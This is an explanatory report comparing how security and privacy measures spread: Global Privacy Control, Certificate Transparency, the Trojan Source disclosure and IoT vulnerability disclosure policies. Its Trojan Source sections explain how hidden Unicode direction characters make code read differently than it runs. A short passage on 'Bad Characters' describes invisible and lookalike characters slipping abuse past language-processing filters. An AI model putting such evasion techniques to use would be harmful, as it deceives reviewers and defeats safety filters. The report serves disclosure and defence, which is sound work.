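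These sums are small for large companies. If a business thought it had a 5% chance of a penalty the size of Disney's, its expected penalty would be $137,500, which may be less than it earns by selling the data. Legal fees, bad publicity and orders to change its systems would add to the expected cost.

Compliance is still incomplete. Slightly more than 200 of the 25,000 most popular websites honoured the signal in November 2022 and 814 did a year later, according to *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023). Amendments to California's privacy law took effect between the two counts. Many of the other sites may not sell data or may fall outside the law, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of the compliance rate.

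Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, came closer to measuring that rate. Between August and November 2025, they loaded 41,034 pages on 7,896 popular sites from computers in California, first with no opt-out and then with several kinds. Some sites publish a short code that tells advertisers what a visitor has chosen. In the older of two formats, "1YNN" becomes "1YYN" when the visitor opts out. With Global Privacy Control on, 610 of 1,310 sites using the older format (46.6%) and 515 of 1,092 using the newer one (47.2%) recorded the opt-out.

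Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, had found compliance rates of 44% in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024 across the formats they checked, but only 15% in April 2024 on the newer format alone. Compliance on that format may have improved a great deal since then, but some of the rise may be due to Aziz and Wilson's lenient definition, which counted a site as compliant if any one part of its code recorded the opt-out. Aziz and Wilson took their measurement in August 2025, before the joint investigation and the Disney settlement, so it can't show whether either had an effect.

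Recording an opt-out doesn't by itself stop tracking. Aziz and Wilson also counted tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to another company when they load. Whichever way they opted out, only 5–7% of sites with such pixels stopped loading them entirely. Most loaded fewer, but 29–38% loaded as many as before or more. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, because a site can keep sending data to a company that works for it under a restrictive contract. Those contracts are private, so an outsider who sees a pixel load can't be sure anyone has broken the law.

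Since January 2026, California has required sites to confirm that they have honoured the signal. Grigsby (2026) complained in *GPC Opt Out* that many consent banners do this confusingly. The confirmation is also still only the site's own claim. In 2025, California passed another law, AB 566, that requires browser makers to offer a setting for sending an opt-out signal. When it passed, Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already had one, but Chrome and Safari did not. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will probably increase the number of people who send the signal, but it does not make a site's response easier to check.

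### How Certificate Transparency works

Organisations called certificate authorities sign the certificates that link each site's name to its encryption key. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities. In general, any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless or compromised authority puts every site at risk.

This happened several times in the years before engineers proposed the logs. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google and other sites. MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, a page in Mozilla's documentation for web developers, lists two other cases. Trustwave had given a customer the power to issue certificates for sites the customer did not own, and a Malaysian authority, DigiCert Sdn Bhd, had issued certificates with weak keys. The owner of an affected site often had no way to learn that a false certificate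 existed.

Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, makes certificates public through this process:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version with the same details to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the website.
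4. When a browser connects, it checks that the certificate carries enough timestamps from logs it trusts. Chrome, Safari and Firefox require two, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. If they are missing, the browser shows an error and does not load the page.
5. Site owners, or companies they hire, search the logs for certificates issued in their names without permission.

A log operator can't delete an entry without being detected. The log combines certificates in pairs into short fingerprints called hashes, then combines those hashes in pairs, forming a tree with a single hash at the top that represents the whole log. Changing or deleting any certificate changes that top hash. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies one hash for each level of the tree, which is about log₂ n hashes for n certificates, or about 30 for a billion.

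The browser's own check is weaker. It confirms that log operators promised to record the certificate but not that they did so, partly because asking a log about a certificate would reveal which site the user was visiting. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used automated proofs to show that the basic system can identify who is at fault only if the log is honest. A dishonest operator could issue a timestamp and leave the certificate out of the log. Google addresses this in Chrome by collecting timestamps from users who have agreed to share them and checking the logs, and Treitz found that such audits can remove the need to trust the log. Even without an audit, a signed timestamp is evidence against an operator that broke its promise, whereas a website's reply to Do Not Track provided no comparable evidence.

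The logs helped investigators find several certificates that Symantec, a large certificate authority, had wrongly issued, and browser makers later stopped trusting the company's certificates. But attackers also search the public logs for new targets, according to *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024).

### Browser makers enforce the rule

Google phased in the requirement in Chrome, beginning with "extended validation" certificates, for which authorities check the owner's identity more thoroughly.

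| Browser | When enforcement began | Certificates covered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | January 2015 | Extended validation certificates |
| Chrome 68 | 24 July 2018 | Public certificates issued after 30 April 2018 |
| Safari | Late 2018 | Public certificates issued after 15 October 2018 |
| Firefox 135 on desktop | 4 February 2025 | Certificates from authorities in Mozilla's trust programme |
| Firefox 145 on Android | Late 2025 | Certificates from authorities in Mozilla's trust programme |

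Google gave certificate authorities plenty of notice. It announced the general rule in October 2016 and asked for specific objections. *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) then announced a new date for the rule to better support other browser makers. The rule still caused disruption. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018), a US government notice, warned that people would see connection errors on internal federal websites whose certificates lacked proof of logging.

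Mozilla waited longer, partly because it objected to early policies that required a timestamp from one particular log operator, according to Keeler's bug report *implement updated certificate transparency policy*. Other browser makers later dropped that requirement. When Firefox began enforcement, Keeler (2025) told site operators in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that sites working in Chrome and Safari should need no changes. Mozilla's rule protected Firefox users but probably led to very little extra logging, because Google and Apple already required it.

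Chrome and Safari together have more than 90% of the browser market. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) concludes it is safe to assume that any certificate a browser receives when setting up a secure connection is in at least one log. This conclusion is inferred from the browsers' rules rather than from a count, but a site with an unlogged public certificate would lose most of its visitors. The number of log entries was already growing exponentially in 2018, the year Chrome's general rule took effect.

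DANE, another protection, shows what can happen without such a rule. It lets a site's owner state in the internet's address system which certificate is genuine. It became a standard in 2012 but still had little browser support in 2020, and sites gained little from publishing this information while browsers did not check it. DANE also needed extra security in the address system, which many operators struggled to configure.

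### A revised specification that nobody used

In 2021 the IETF formally replaced the first version of Certificate Transparency with RFC 9162. In that document, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling wrote that the intent was for browsers eventually to refuse certificates that do not appear in a log. Chrome and Safari had by then enforced the first version for about three years.

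The working group had tried to fit the text to practice. It changed one MUST to SHOULD after several implementers said that real logs could not comply, according to IESG's *Document Action* (2021), the approval notice from the IETF's steering group. It also published the document as Experimental, a status below the IETF's standards track, because there were no deployed implementations and little operating experience.

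Five years later, Treitz knew of no implementation that had adopted the second version. Participants in *Certificate Transparency versions and status of CTv2*, a 2024 discussion on the forum of the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, knew of no logs using it either. They pointed out that Google and Apple accepted only logs built to the first version. Sunlight, a log design launched that year, also builds on the first version.

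The original specification is also Experimental, so formal status can't explain why one version spread and the other didn't. The episode suggests that even specialists who already support an idea won't adopt a revised version if browser makers don't require it. But Google and Apple were enforcing the older, incompatible version, so this isn't a clean test of adoption without enforcement. A company that ran a log under the new version would have paid to issue timestamps that no major browser accepted. The improvements may also have been too small to justify switching.

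### Why the results differed

Browser makers can enforce Certificate Transparency because they can stop a non-compliant certificate from working for their users. A certificate authority that doesn't comply is nearly certain to be caught, and it would lose its business because certificates that fail in Chrome are almost impossible to sell. Complying takes little effort because software submits the certificates automatically. No browser maker could enforce Do Not Track in the same way, since nothing in the connection proved that a site had obeyed the request.

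But the two cases differ in too many other ways to credit the gatekeeper alone. For Certificate Transparency, a few hundred certificate authorities could make the change for millions of websites, most of which had to do nothing. Do Not Track needed cooperation from many sites and advertising companies, for which complying meant giving up income. Certificate logging might well have spread without a strict rule, though more slowly, and Do Not Track might have failed even with a reliable way to check compliance if nobody had been willing to punish violations.

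Comparing Do Not Track with Global Privacy Control comes closer to isolating the effect of a penalty, because the signals and the businesses receiving them are similar. About half of the sites where researchers could test compliance recorded the Global Privacy Control opt-out. No equally good measurement exists for Do Not Track, and complying with Global Privacy Control also requires less of a site.

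The gatekeepers' own interests also matter. Google had good reason to want trustworthy certificates because the DigiNotar attackers had targeted it, and logging did not threaten its main business. Tracking is different because Google earns most of its money from advertising. Browser makers could have blocked known tracking companies without waiting for websites to cooperate, and Mozilla and Apple now block many of them by default. Google has not done the same in Chrome, the most widely used browser.

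## One flaw reported to many vendors: the Trojan Source disclosure

In 2021 Ross Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Nicholas Boucher found a way to write source code that looks harmless to a reader but does something else when it runs. The flaw affected almost every programming language. They privately told 19 suppliers of software development tools about the flaw and when they would publish it. No gatekeeper could force these suppliers to act, as browser makers had forced certificate authorities to use public logs. Because the suppliers all heard about much the same flaw within a few months, their responses are easier to compare than most adoption rates.

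### Code that reads two ways

Programmers write source code as text, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for a computer. Most languages accept text in Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems a number. English runs from left to right, while Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode includes invisible characters that change the direction of the text around them. If one of these characters comes before "abc", a screen can show "cba" while the file still holds "abc".

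Compilers usually reject stray invisible characters in code, but they ignore the contents of comments (notes for human readers) and accept almost anything in strings (quoted text). An attacker who hides direction characters in either place can make part of a comment look like working code, or working code look like a comment. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) describes a program that appears to take 50 from a bank balance of 100. The text describing the function hides an instruction to stop early, so the balance stays at 100.

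Open-source projects are particularly exposed because they accept code from strangers and rely on reviewers to read it. The hidden characters also survive copying and pasting from a website. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust. They also showed that lookalike letters, such as the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н, can make two different functions appear to have the same name.

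"Trojan Source" reported no serious attack that used the method. GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, searched more than a billion changes made in 2021 and found 7,444 that contained unclosed direction characters. About 99% were false alarms, often from programming tools that had inserted the characters and left them unclosed. The suppliers were therefore asked to fix a flaw that had not yet hurt their customers.

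### The recommended defence

The simplest defence is for compilers to reject every direction character. A developer who needs one in a message can write a visible code for it instead. Boucher and Anderson preferred a narrower rule that would still allow most Hebrew and Arabic comments. A comment or string that starts a change of direction must also end it, so that the change can't affect the surrounding code. They wanted this check on by default, with a specific setting for developers who needed to turn it off.

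"Trojan Source" recommended that code editors and code-hosting sites show the invisible characters as symbols and warn about them. Companies could also scan their own code before building a product, without waiting for any supplier to act.

This advice was feasible and easy to verify. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Krebs on Security (2021) that the attack had "a very easy signature to scan for". Boucher and Anderson published their sample programs, so anyone could run one through a compiler and see whether it produced a warning or error. Some tools already had part of the defence. The editor vim displayed direction characters as numbers, and the Rust compiler warned about lookalike letters.

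False alarms would have caused little trouble overall. GitHub's search matched fewer than one change in 100,000, although the search pattern was designed for Java's syntax. Developers who write in Hebrew or Arabic would see more warnings than others. The suppliers had a weaker incentive to act, because an attack would mostly harm people who used the resulting software.

### Who acted

Boucher and Anderson sent the first reports on 25 July 2021 and published on 1 November, 99 days later. All 19 suppliers confirmed receiving a report, and nine committed to releasing a fix. On the day of publication, Anderson told Krebs on Security that about half of the organisations maintaining the affected languages had promised fixes and that others were dragging their feet. Rust had already issued a security advisory.

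Later counts sound more favourable, but they can't be read as a rise from nine, which counted promises among the original 19 suppliers. The reports eventually reached more organisations, including three vendors added by the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps researchers report flaws, and the security teams of 21 operating systems. A 2022 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, reported that most of the affected development teams had taken action, some after "a bit of prodding". Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, credited the disclosure with fixes to "dozens" of tools.

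Boucher and Anderson named these outcomes:

| Tool | Maintainer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Company | Shows direction characters and a warning |
| Bitbucket | Company | Shows direction characters |
| GitLab | Company | Shows direction characters and possible lookalike letters |
| Visual Studio Code | Company | Shows both by default |
| Emacs | Nonprofit project | Highlights suspected misuse |
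| Rust | Nonprofit project | Compiler reports an error |
| GCC | Nonprofit project | Compiler warns by default |
| LLVM | Nonprofit project | Added checks to a separate tool but no compiler warning |
| Java | Company (Oracle) | Declined and called it a problem for editors |

*Talking Trojan* (2022), the researchers' account of the disclosure, treated it as a natural experiment for comparing firms with nonprofits. The named outcomes don't show a clear advantage for either. They also make it hard to separate the effect of organisation type from that of tool type, because all the companies that acted ran editors or code-hosting sites, while most of the nonprofits maintained compilers. Changes to an editor are easier to accept than changes to a compiler, since an editor can reveal a hidden character without rejecting anyone's code.

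Many nonprofit projects had no way to receive a secret report and prepare a fix before publication, but companies often helped. Businesses that sell Linux operating systems had the money and a commercial reason to get common open-source tools repaired, and they often employed the tools' maintainers. A project with few resources of its own could therefore respond quickly if a company depended on it.

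### Contractors and bug bounties

How a supplier handled reports seems to have mattered more than whether it was a company. Seven of the 19 suppliers received reports through an outside platform, six through their own web portals, and six by email. According to the 2021 preprint of *Trojan Source*, recipients tended to close the report immediately as no threat because it didn't resemble a familiar type of flaw. This happened particularly often at suppliers that had outsourced decisions about bug bounties, the rewards for reported flaws. Boucher and Anderson could usually get the case reopened through a personal contact at the company, or by asking the contractor to put them in touch with the company's full-time security staff.

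In CyberWire's podcast interview *Using bidirectionality override characters to obscure code* (2021), Anderson blamed the contracts for outsourced disclosure programmes. A company pays a contractor a monthly fee to run the programme and sets prices for particular types of flaw, so the contractor has little reason to spend time on an unusual one. He thought some companies only appeared to have a disclosure system. His explanation is plausible, but it comes from a researcher whose own reports had been turned away, and there are no separate published response rates for the seven outsourced programmes and the others.

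Eleven suppliers offered bounties, but only five paid one. The payments averaged $2,246 and totaled about $11,200, for a flaw that affected almost the whole industry. Boucher and Anderson noted that exploits for major platforms could sell for seven figures. Bounties may encourage researchers to report flaws, but they don't necessarily lead suppliers to fix them.

The summary of *Talking Trojan* on Light Blue Touchpaper also warned of a "potentially dangerous misalignment of incentives" between company bounty programmes and systems for coordinating many vendors. A bounty programme typically pays for information about one company's product, while coordination requires the researcher to tell that company's competitors as well. Almost every type of recipient required a different procedure, such as a web form, encrypted email or a mailing list for operating systems.

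Vendors were less likely to respond to neutral, academic-style descriptions than to reports stating that a named product was at risk. They were more likely to read a report carefully if the flaw had an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. The affected vendor normally requests that entry, but Boucher and Anderson obtained one from MITRE, which issues entries when nobody else will, 85 days after their first report. MITRE listed the flaw against the Unicode specification rather than any one vendor's product.

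### The deadline and the press

People had described similar tricks before 2021. A public report to the Go language project mentioned one but did not lead to a fix, and Anderson said that Unicode's designers had included a "very quiet warning" that nobody followed up. Several suppliers acted only after receiving a private report with a publication date. The deadline probably helped, but its effect can't be separated out, because the researchers also supplied working attacks in many languages and no supplier was without a deadline.

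A shared deadline also gave some recipients much less time than others. The mailing list for operating systems allows at most 14 days of secrecy, so Boucher and Anderson told its members on 18 October, two weeks before publication. GitHub's search revealed two cases in which recipients of the private reports had publicly experimented with the attack before the deadline.

Anderson told CyberWire that he and Boucher sought as much publicity as possible because some tools remained unrepaired. An attacker could target a Java program at a company whose editors also lacked a fix. Publicity would prompt companies' security chiefs to check their tools. Boucher and Anderson also urged governments and businesses to find out what their suppliers had done and put pressure on them. But nobody measured how many suppliers changed their response because of press coverage.

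### Whose job was the repair?

Oracle's Java team argued that the compiler had read the code correctly and the editor had displayed it misleadingly, so editors should change. LLVM's maintainers worried that checking for the characters would slow down their compiler, so they put the checks into clang-tidy, a separate program that developers can run to look for suspicious code.

Both decisions reflected the broader view that a compiler translates a language according to its rules and can't protect developers from every mistake. If the rules allow direction characters in comments, a compiler that rejects them is enforcing a rule the language doesn't have. On this view, the people who define the language should change it, or developers should use a separate checking tool.

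Boucher and Anderson conceded that the flaw was "strictly speaking" a matter for programming languages. They still wanted compilers to defend against it because every program has to pass through one, whatever editor or website its developers use. Compilers already warn about some dangerous code that their language permits. GCC and clang, LLVM's compiler for C, warn by default about `gets`, an old and unsafe C function for reading input.

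The researchers have the better case on whether compilers should check for the attack by default. A separate tool protects only developers who know about it and choose to run it, and those who know about the attack need it least. LLVM's concern about speed was legitimate, but GCC added a warning and turned it on by default, so at least one large compiler project considered the effect on speed acceptable. Oracle's diagnosis was also reasonable, because the code deceives a reviewer before a compiler sees it. That is a reason to fix editors, but it doesn't explain why Java should go without a compiler check as well when many developers use old or unusual editors.

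Each supplier could point to another that could fix the problem. Once GitHub displayed the characters, a compiler team could expect some attacks to be caught there, so it had less to gain from adding its own check. Boucher said in the CyberWire interview that fixes at any of these levels were reasonable and that the best strategy was to have them at every level.

### What the Unicode Consortium recommended

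The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, took up the problem after publication. In January 2022, *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) proposed a working group of experts on Unicode, security and programming languages. The group's first changes to the core specifications followed in September 2022. The Unicode Consortium (2023) announced the group's final product, Unicode Technical Standard 55, a year later, almost two years after the attack became public.

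The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), the second version of that standard, rejects a ban on direction characters, partly because a ban would not stop the deception. In one of its examples, a loop appears to run from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last, but the code gives the letters in the opposite order, so the loop never runs. The Hebrew letters alone, without any direction characters, change the order in which the line is displayed.

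A ban would also cause problems for honest programmers. If someone translates the error message in an ordinary line of code into Hebrew, a simple editor may split the message in two and show the values after it in the wrong order. Correctly placed direction characters can fix this.

The standard instead recommends that editors display code according to its structure, so that a right-to-left comment or string can't change the display order of the code around it. It also recommends that language designers allow direction characters between the elements of a program, and that toolmakers provide a converter that removes misleading direction characters and inserts the right ones. Maintainers worried about deception can require this conversion for all their project's code, so that it displays correctly even in editors that don't implement the standard. For lookalike letters, the standard specifies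 a check for names that mix writing systems.

This advice shifts some of the work to editors, as Oracle had wanted, but it also covers compiler warnings and other checks. Each type of supplier gets a task it can carry out without waiting for the others. A toolmaker can also claim conformance with one part, such as the display rules, if it follows that part exactly and states which version it used. Adoption remains voluntary, since a product can conform to the main Unicode Standard without following any of this advice.

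### When a repair upstream doesn't reach products

A compiler is an "upstream" component, meaning that many other products depend on it. Fixing one compiler can protect thousands of programs, and the developers who build them may only have to update. Many don't update, though, and Boucher pointed out that old versions of compilers stay in use and will never warn about direction characters.

Embedded devices, such as routers and cameras, show how large this gap can be. In *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, Yu and colleagues (2022) looked for standard protections against memory errors in more than 10,000 copies of Linux-based device software. These protections had long been available but were several times rarer on the devices than on desktop computers, and adoption was not improving. Likely causes included old kernels (the core of an operating system), build tools that restricted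 which protections a vendor could use, and the reuse of programs already compiled without protection.

Each of these habits blocks an upstream fix. A vendor that keeps an old compiler never receives the new check, and one that updates its compiler but copies in an already compiled program doesn't run the check on that program. Device makers often have little reason to change, since updating tools costs money and can break working products, and customers rarely see the difference.

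An outdated compiler matters somewhat less for Trojan Source than for memory protections. If an open-source project catches a malicious change with an up-to-date compiler, every device maker that later uses the project benefits, including those with old tools. But this doesn't protect the code a device maker writes itself. It is also harder to verify whether a maker has adopted the defense. Researchers can find many memory protections by examining a finished device, but they usually can't tell from it whether the maker's compiler checked for direction characters.

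Advice to upstream suppliers therefore works best when the companies that use their tools also receive a separate recommendation. The compiler team can turn the check on by default, and the product vendor can keep its compiler up to date and rebuild old components from source. Certificate Transparency avoided most of this problem because browsers update themselves on millions of computers, while compiler teams have no comparable way to retire old versions.

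### The response to a similar flaw in language systems

Boucher, Anderson and other researchers had begun by attacking software that processes human language with invisible and lookalike characters. Text that looked normal to a person could get abuse past a filter or make a translation system produce nonsense. They called this flaw Bad Characters and disclosed it to four suppliers of large language-processing systems.

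The suppliers were much less responsive than the makers of programming tools. When Boucher and Anderson spoke about the two disclosures in 2022, only Google had done anything, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, and Microsoft later began work on a fix. The researchers suggested that data scientists might have a different culture from programmers, that large models are slower and more expensive to rebuild and test, and that the press took less interest. The time and expense of rebuilding models are probably not the whole explanation, because a supplier can filter out many invisible characters before text reaches a model.

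Four suppliers are too few to establish a general difference, and these systems predate today's chatbots. The episode is better evidence that established reporting habits did not carry over automatically to machine learning. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) similarly argued in *Securing AI* that 40 years of disclosure practice had often shortened the time between finding and fixing a software flaw, but that the practice had to adapt to machine learning.

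The 19 toolmakers look responsive compared with the organisations in more recent studies of private reports, though those organisations were not AI developers. In *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023), van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij reported an email flaw to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure that were legally required to respond. Even among those with a disclosure policy, half of the reports were still unanswered and the flaw unrepaired after 90 days. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes reporting leaks of personal data through links in text messages. The researchers got no response about 132 web domains and could not reach anyone about another 27. One provider had received so many fraudulent reports that it assumed theirs was a scam too.

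*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) compared organisations that received a report of their security problems with organisations that did not, a comparison the Trojan Source disclosure lacked. The researchers found problems at many of 129 French shipping and port organisations and sent private reports covering 40 of them. Eight months later, the organisations had fixed about half of the serious problems, at the same rate whether or not they had received a report. The two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also sent only a single email and named no organisation in their paper, so ignoring the report carried little risk of public embarrassment.

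## Publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy: from advice to law

In a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company tells outsiders how to report a security flaw and what it will do with the report. Without one, a researcher who finds a flaw in a baby monitor may have nowhere to report it except a customer service form. The Trojan Source researchers had trouble getting their reports to the right people even at large software companies.

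To publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company needs only a web page, an inbox that someone reads and a person who can judge the reports. Outsiders can check for the page without opening the product. But a manufacturer has little to gain, because much of the benefit goes to customers and to strangers whom attackers might target through hijacked devices. In 2018 fewer than one in ten makers of popular connected devices had a policy. By 2025 four in ten did, and Britain had made publishing one a legal duty.

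### From a British code to a European standard

In 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for makers of connected consumer devices, such as cameras, speakers and door locks. The second of its 13 guidelines asked companies to publish a disclosure policy. Pandza (2021), in *EN 303 645*, dates the start of ETSI's work on a European standard for the same products to June 2018. Manufacturers had complained of a "jungle of guidance" with no common baseline, according to Pandza and Meister's *ETSI standards on consumer IoT security* (2020). (IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday objects with an internet connection.)

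ETSI published the standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. A summary by the Spanish security laboratory jtsec, *table requirements and provisions ETSI EN 303 645*, marks the disclosure policy as mandatory because the manufacturer "shall" publish one. The next provision only recommends a response, saying that companies "should" act on reported flaws in a timely manner.

Some mandatory provisions depend on the hardware. A device needs a secure way to install updates unless it is a "constrained device", one whose physical limits make this impossible. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), a specification with the same title as the standard, lists energy supply, bandwidth, processing power and memory as typical limits. A window sensor that has to run for years on a small battery might qualify. The requirement to publish a disclosure policy has no such exception, because the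 policy is published on a website and doesn't depend on the device's hardware.

The standard applies a "comply or explain" rule to its recommendations. A manufacturer may skip a recommendation if it records why, and ETSI supplies a form for this at the back of the document. The rule spares manufacturers from adding protections that make no sense for their products. But the standard doesn't require them to publish the form, so customers may never see the reasons. ETSI expects to turn some recommendations into requirements as products become more secure.

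The standard was voluntary. In November 2021, more than a year after it appeared, only 21.6% of manufacturers in an annual survey had a policy that researchers could easily find. The Internet of All Things, a trade site, reported this level as "unacceptably low".

### What the British law requires

The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) took effect on 29 April 2024. They ban easily guessed default passwords and make manufacturers state how long they will supply security updates. They also require each manufacturer to publish:

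- at least one contact for reporting security problems;
- when a person who reports a problem will receive an acknowledgement;
- when that person will receive status updates, until the company resolves the problem.

This information must be clear, free, in English and available without handing over personal details, all of which an inspector can check in minutes.

The duty is narrow, though. The regulations set no maximum waiting time, so a company could promise to acknowledge reports within three months and still comply. They don't require it to repair reported flaws, and they don't protect a researcher from a lawsuit. A manufacturer that follows the policy provision in EN 303 645, which is worded as a "shall", automatically meets this part of the law. The standard also recommends timely repair, using "should", but the regulations left that as advice.

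Under later amendments, products with certain Japanese or Singaporean security labels also count as compliant. The law exempts most laptops and desktop computers, as well as medical devices, vehicles and some other products that have their own rules. Importers and retailers have duties too, and the parent Act allows fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the adoption rule's terms, Britain raised the penalty for failing to publish a disclosure policy, which was already easy to detect.

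### Eight years of counts

Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, has counted disclosure policies every year since 2018. Its researchers use the best-seller lists of online retailers around the world to identify manufacturers of connected products, then search each manufacturer's website for a policy. The latest report, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), covers 2025.

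The share of consumer IoT manufacturers that gave researchers a way to report flaws rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 13.3% in 2019, 18.9% in 2020, 21.6% in 2021 and 27.11% in 2022. It fell to 23.99% in 2023, then rose to 35.59% in 2024 and 40.53% (199 of 491 manufacturers) in 2025. The share fell in 2023 because Copper Horse had enlarged its sample from 332 manufacturers to 446, as Neve and Rogers (2024) explain in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*. The number of manufacturers with a policy rose that year from 90 to 107, but most of the added companies had none.

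Copper Horse also applies a stricter test, modelled on the British rules. To pass, a manufacturer needs a policy and some information about how quickly it will respond. In 2025, 27.7% passed.

| Manufacturers in the sample | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with response times | 42 | 97 | 136 |
| Policy without response times | 65 | 66 | 63 |
| No policy | 339 | 295 | 292 |
| Total | 446 | 458 | 491 |

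The sample changes every year as companies enter and leave the market. In 2025 Copper Horse added 68 manufacturers, of which only 16 (23.5%) had a policy, and removed 35. The published counts imply that almost none of the 35 had one. The additions lowered the overall rate roughly as much as the removals raised it. Among the 423 manufacturers in the sample in both years, the rate rose from about 39% to 43%, close to the rise in the overall rate.

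Every manufacturer counts equally in these figures, however many devices it sells. Panesar and colleagues have no sales data, but they also looked at the most popular connected products at large retailers in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. In 2025, all 15 manufacturers sampled at each of three British chains, Currys, John Lewis and Argos, had a policy, compared with only 9 of 15 at Amazon's British site. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from the many small brands sold on large online marketplaces.

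### Whether the law caused the rise

John Moor runs the IoT Security Foundation, the industry body that publishes the survey. In a blog post about the 2025 results, Moor (2026) called the figures for retailers "the direct impact" of the British regulations. The retailer samples from the two most recent editions give him some support:

| Popular manufacturers with a policy, by location of retailer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
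|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| European Union | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| United States | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

The figures for British and EU retailers were level in 2023. In the year the law took effect, the British figure rose by 17 percentage points and the EU figure by 5. A British law should produce this pattern, although the British sample also nearly doubled that year.

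The next year, however, the American figure rose by 32 points with no comparable American law in force. Some of the rise probably comes from a change of method. In 2025 Copper Horse limited each retailer to its 15 most popular manufacturers, which are likely to include a larger share of well-known brands. The Walmart sample shrank from 29 manufacturers to 15, and the share with a policy rose from 28% to 73%.

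American retailers also make a poor control group. A manufacturer that sells cameras in both countries can publish one policy for both, so a policy written to satisfy British inspectors also counts in the American sample. The British law may have raised the figures everywhere, or manufacturers may have adopted policies for other reasons, such as the approaching EU rules. The retailer figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

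The long-run trend is the best argument against Moor's claim. Adoption rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022, before the law took effect, and by 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. In 2022 Copper Horse projected that adoption would be slightly under 40% in 2025, which was almost exactly right. Panesar and colleagues see a continuing trend but "not an accelerated trend", which they find concerning given how many governments are legislating.

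But this comparison is biased against the law, because the 2022 projection used the older, smaller sample, and the companies added in 2023 were further behind. In 2023, Copper Horse projected less than 35% by 2025 for the enlarged sample, and the actual figure was more than five points higher. The earlier trend also doesn't reliably show what would have happened without a law. Parliament passed the parent Act in 2022, after years of public discussion, and some manufacturers may have prepared early.

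Between 2023 and 2025, the number of manufacturers whose policies gave response times more than tripled, from 42 to 136. The number with a policy but no response times hardly changed, so all the net growth was in the kind of policy that British law requires. EN 303 645 has also called for response times since 2020, but fewer than one manufacturer in ten complied in 2023. Panesar and colleagues also found new policies that mention the British law by name.

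The law probably caused part of the rise, especially in 2024, and it very likely changed what companies wrote. It is harder to say how many would have published something anyway. But in 2025, a year after the law took effect, six of the 15 popular manufacturers sampled at Amazon's British site and four of 15 at Tesco still had no policy. Some of their products may be exempt, but manufacturers that ignore a duty this easy to check must think a penalty is unlikely.

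### Policies without a working process

Many of the new policies are hard to find. The customary places for a policy are a page called "/security" and a file called security.txt, whose format the IETF has standardised. Panesar and colleagues found that recent adopters often used neither. Some put the policy in the legal section of their website, and others had policies that could be found only through a search engine. A company that wanted reports would probably make its policy easy to find, so these manufacturers may have written theirs mainly for regulators.

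Policies also go out of date or disappear. Tefal's product manuals still list the address of a policy page that no longer loads. The security.txt file of Life360, which makes Tile tracking tags, had been expired for almost three years, and both links that Copper Horse tested in HP's file were broken. The researchers could not find a policy in 2025 for five manufacturers that had one in 2024.

Even a maintained page is weak evidence of how a company handles reports. HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many companies, publishes how often each client responds within its recommended times. The figure was 11% for Peloton, the exercise bike company, and 33% for Weber, a barbecue maker that seems to have adopted its policy because of the British law. Both companies pass Copper Horse's stricter test. These two companies may not be typical, and some flaws take a long time to investigate,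 but the earlier study by van Hove and colleagues found a similar gap between policy and practice among public bodies and infrastructure operators.

### What holds companies back

For *People were not happy when admitting mistakes* (2026), Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues interviewed 18 security professionals at 15 organisations between February 2025 and January 2026. Twelve of the organisations had a disclosure programme.

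Companies considering a programme mostly feared getting too many reports, many of them worthless. Those that went ahead usually received many at the start and then a manageable number, which one participant put at one or two a week. A Spanish financial company received an estimated 2,000 outside reports a year, of which about 100 were valid. It was still one of the 12 organisations that found most of their flaws themselves. Participants generally thought the cost reasonable, and one called a programme "a cheap way to have security testing".

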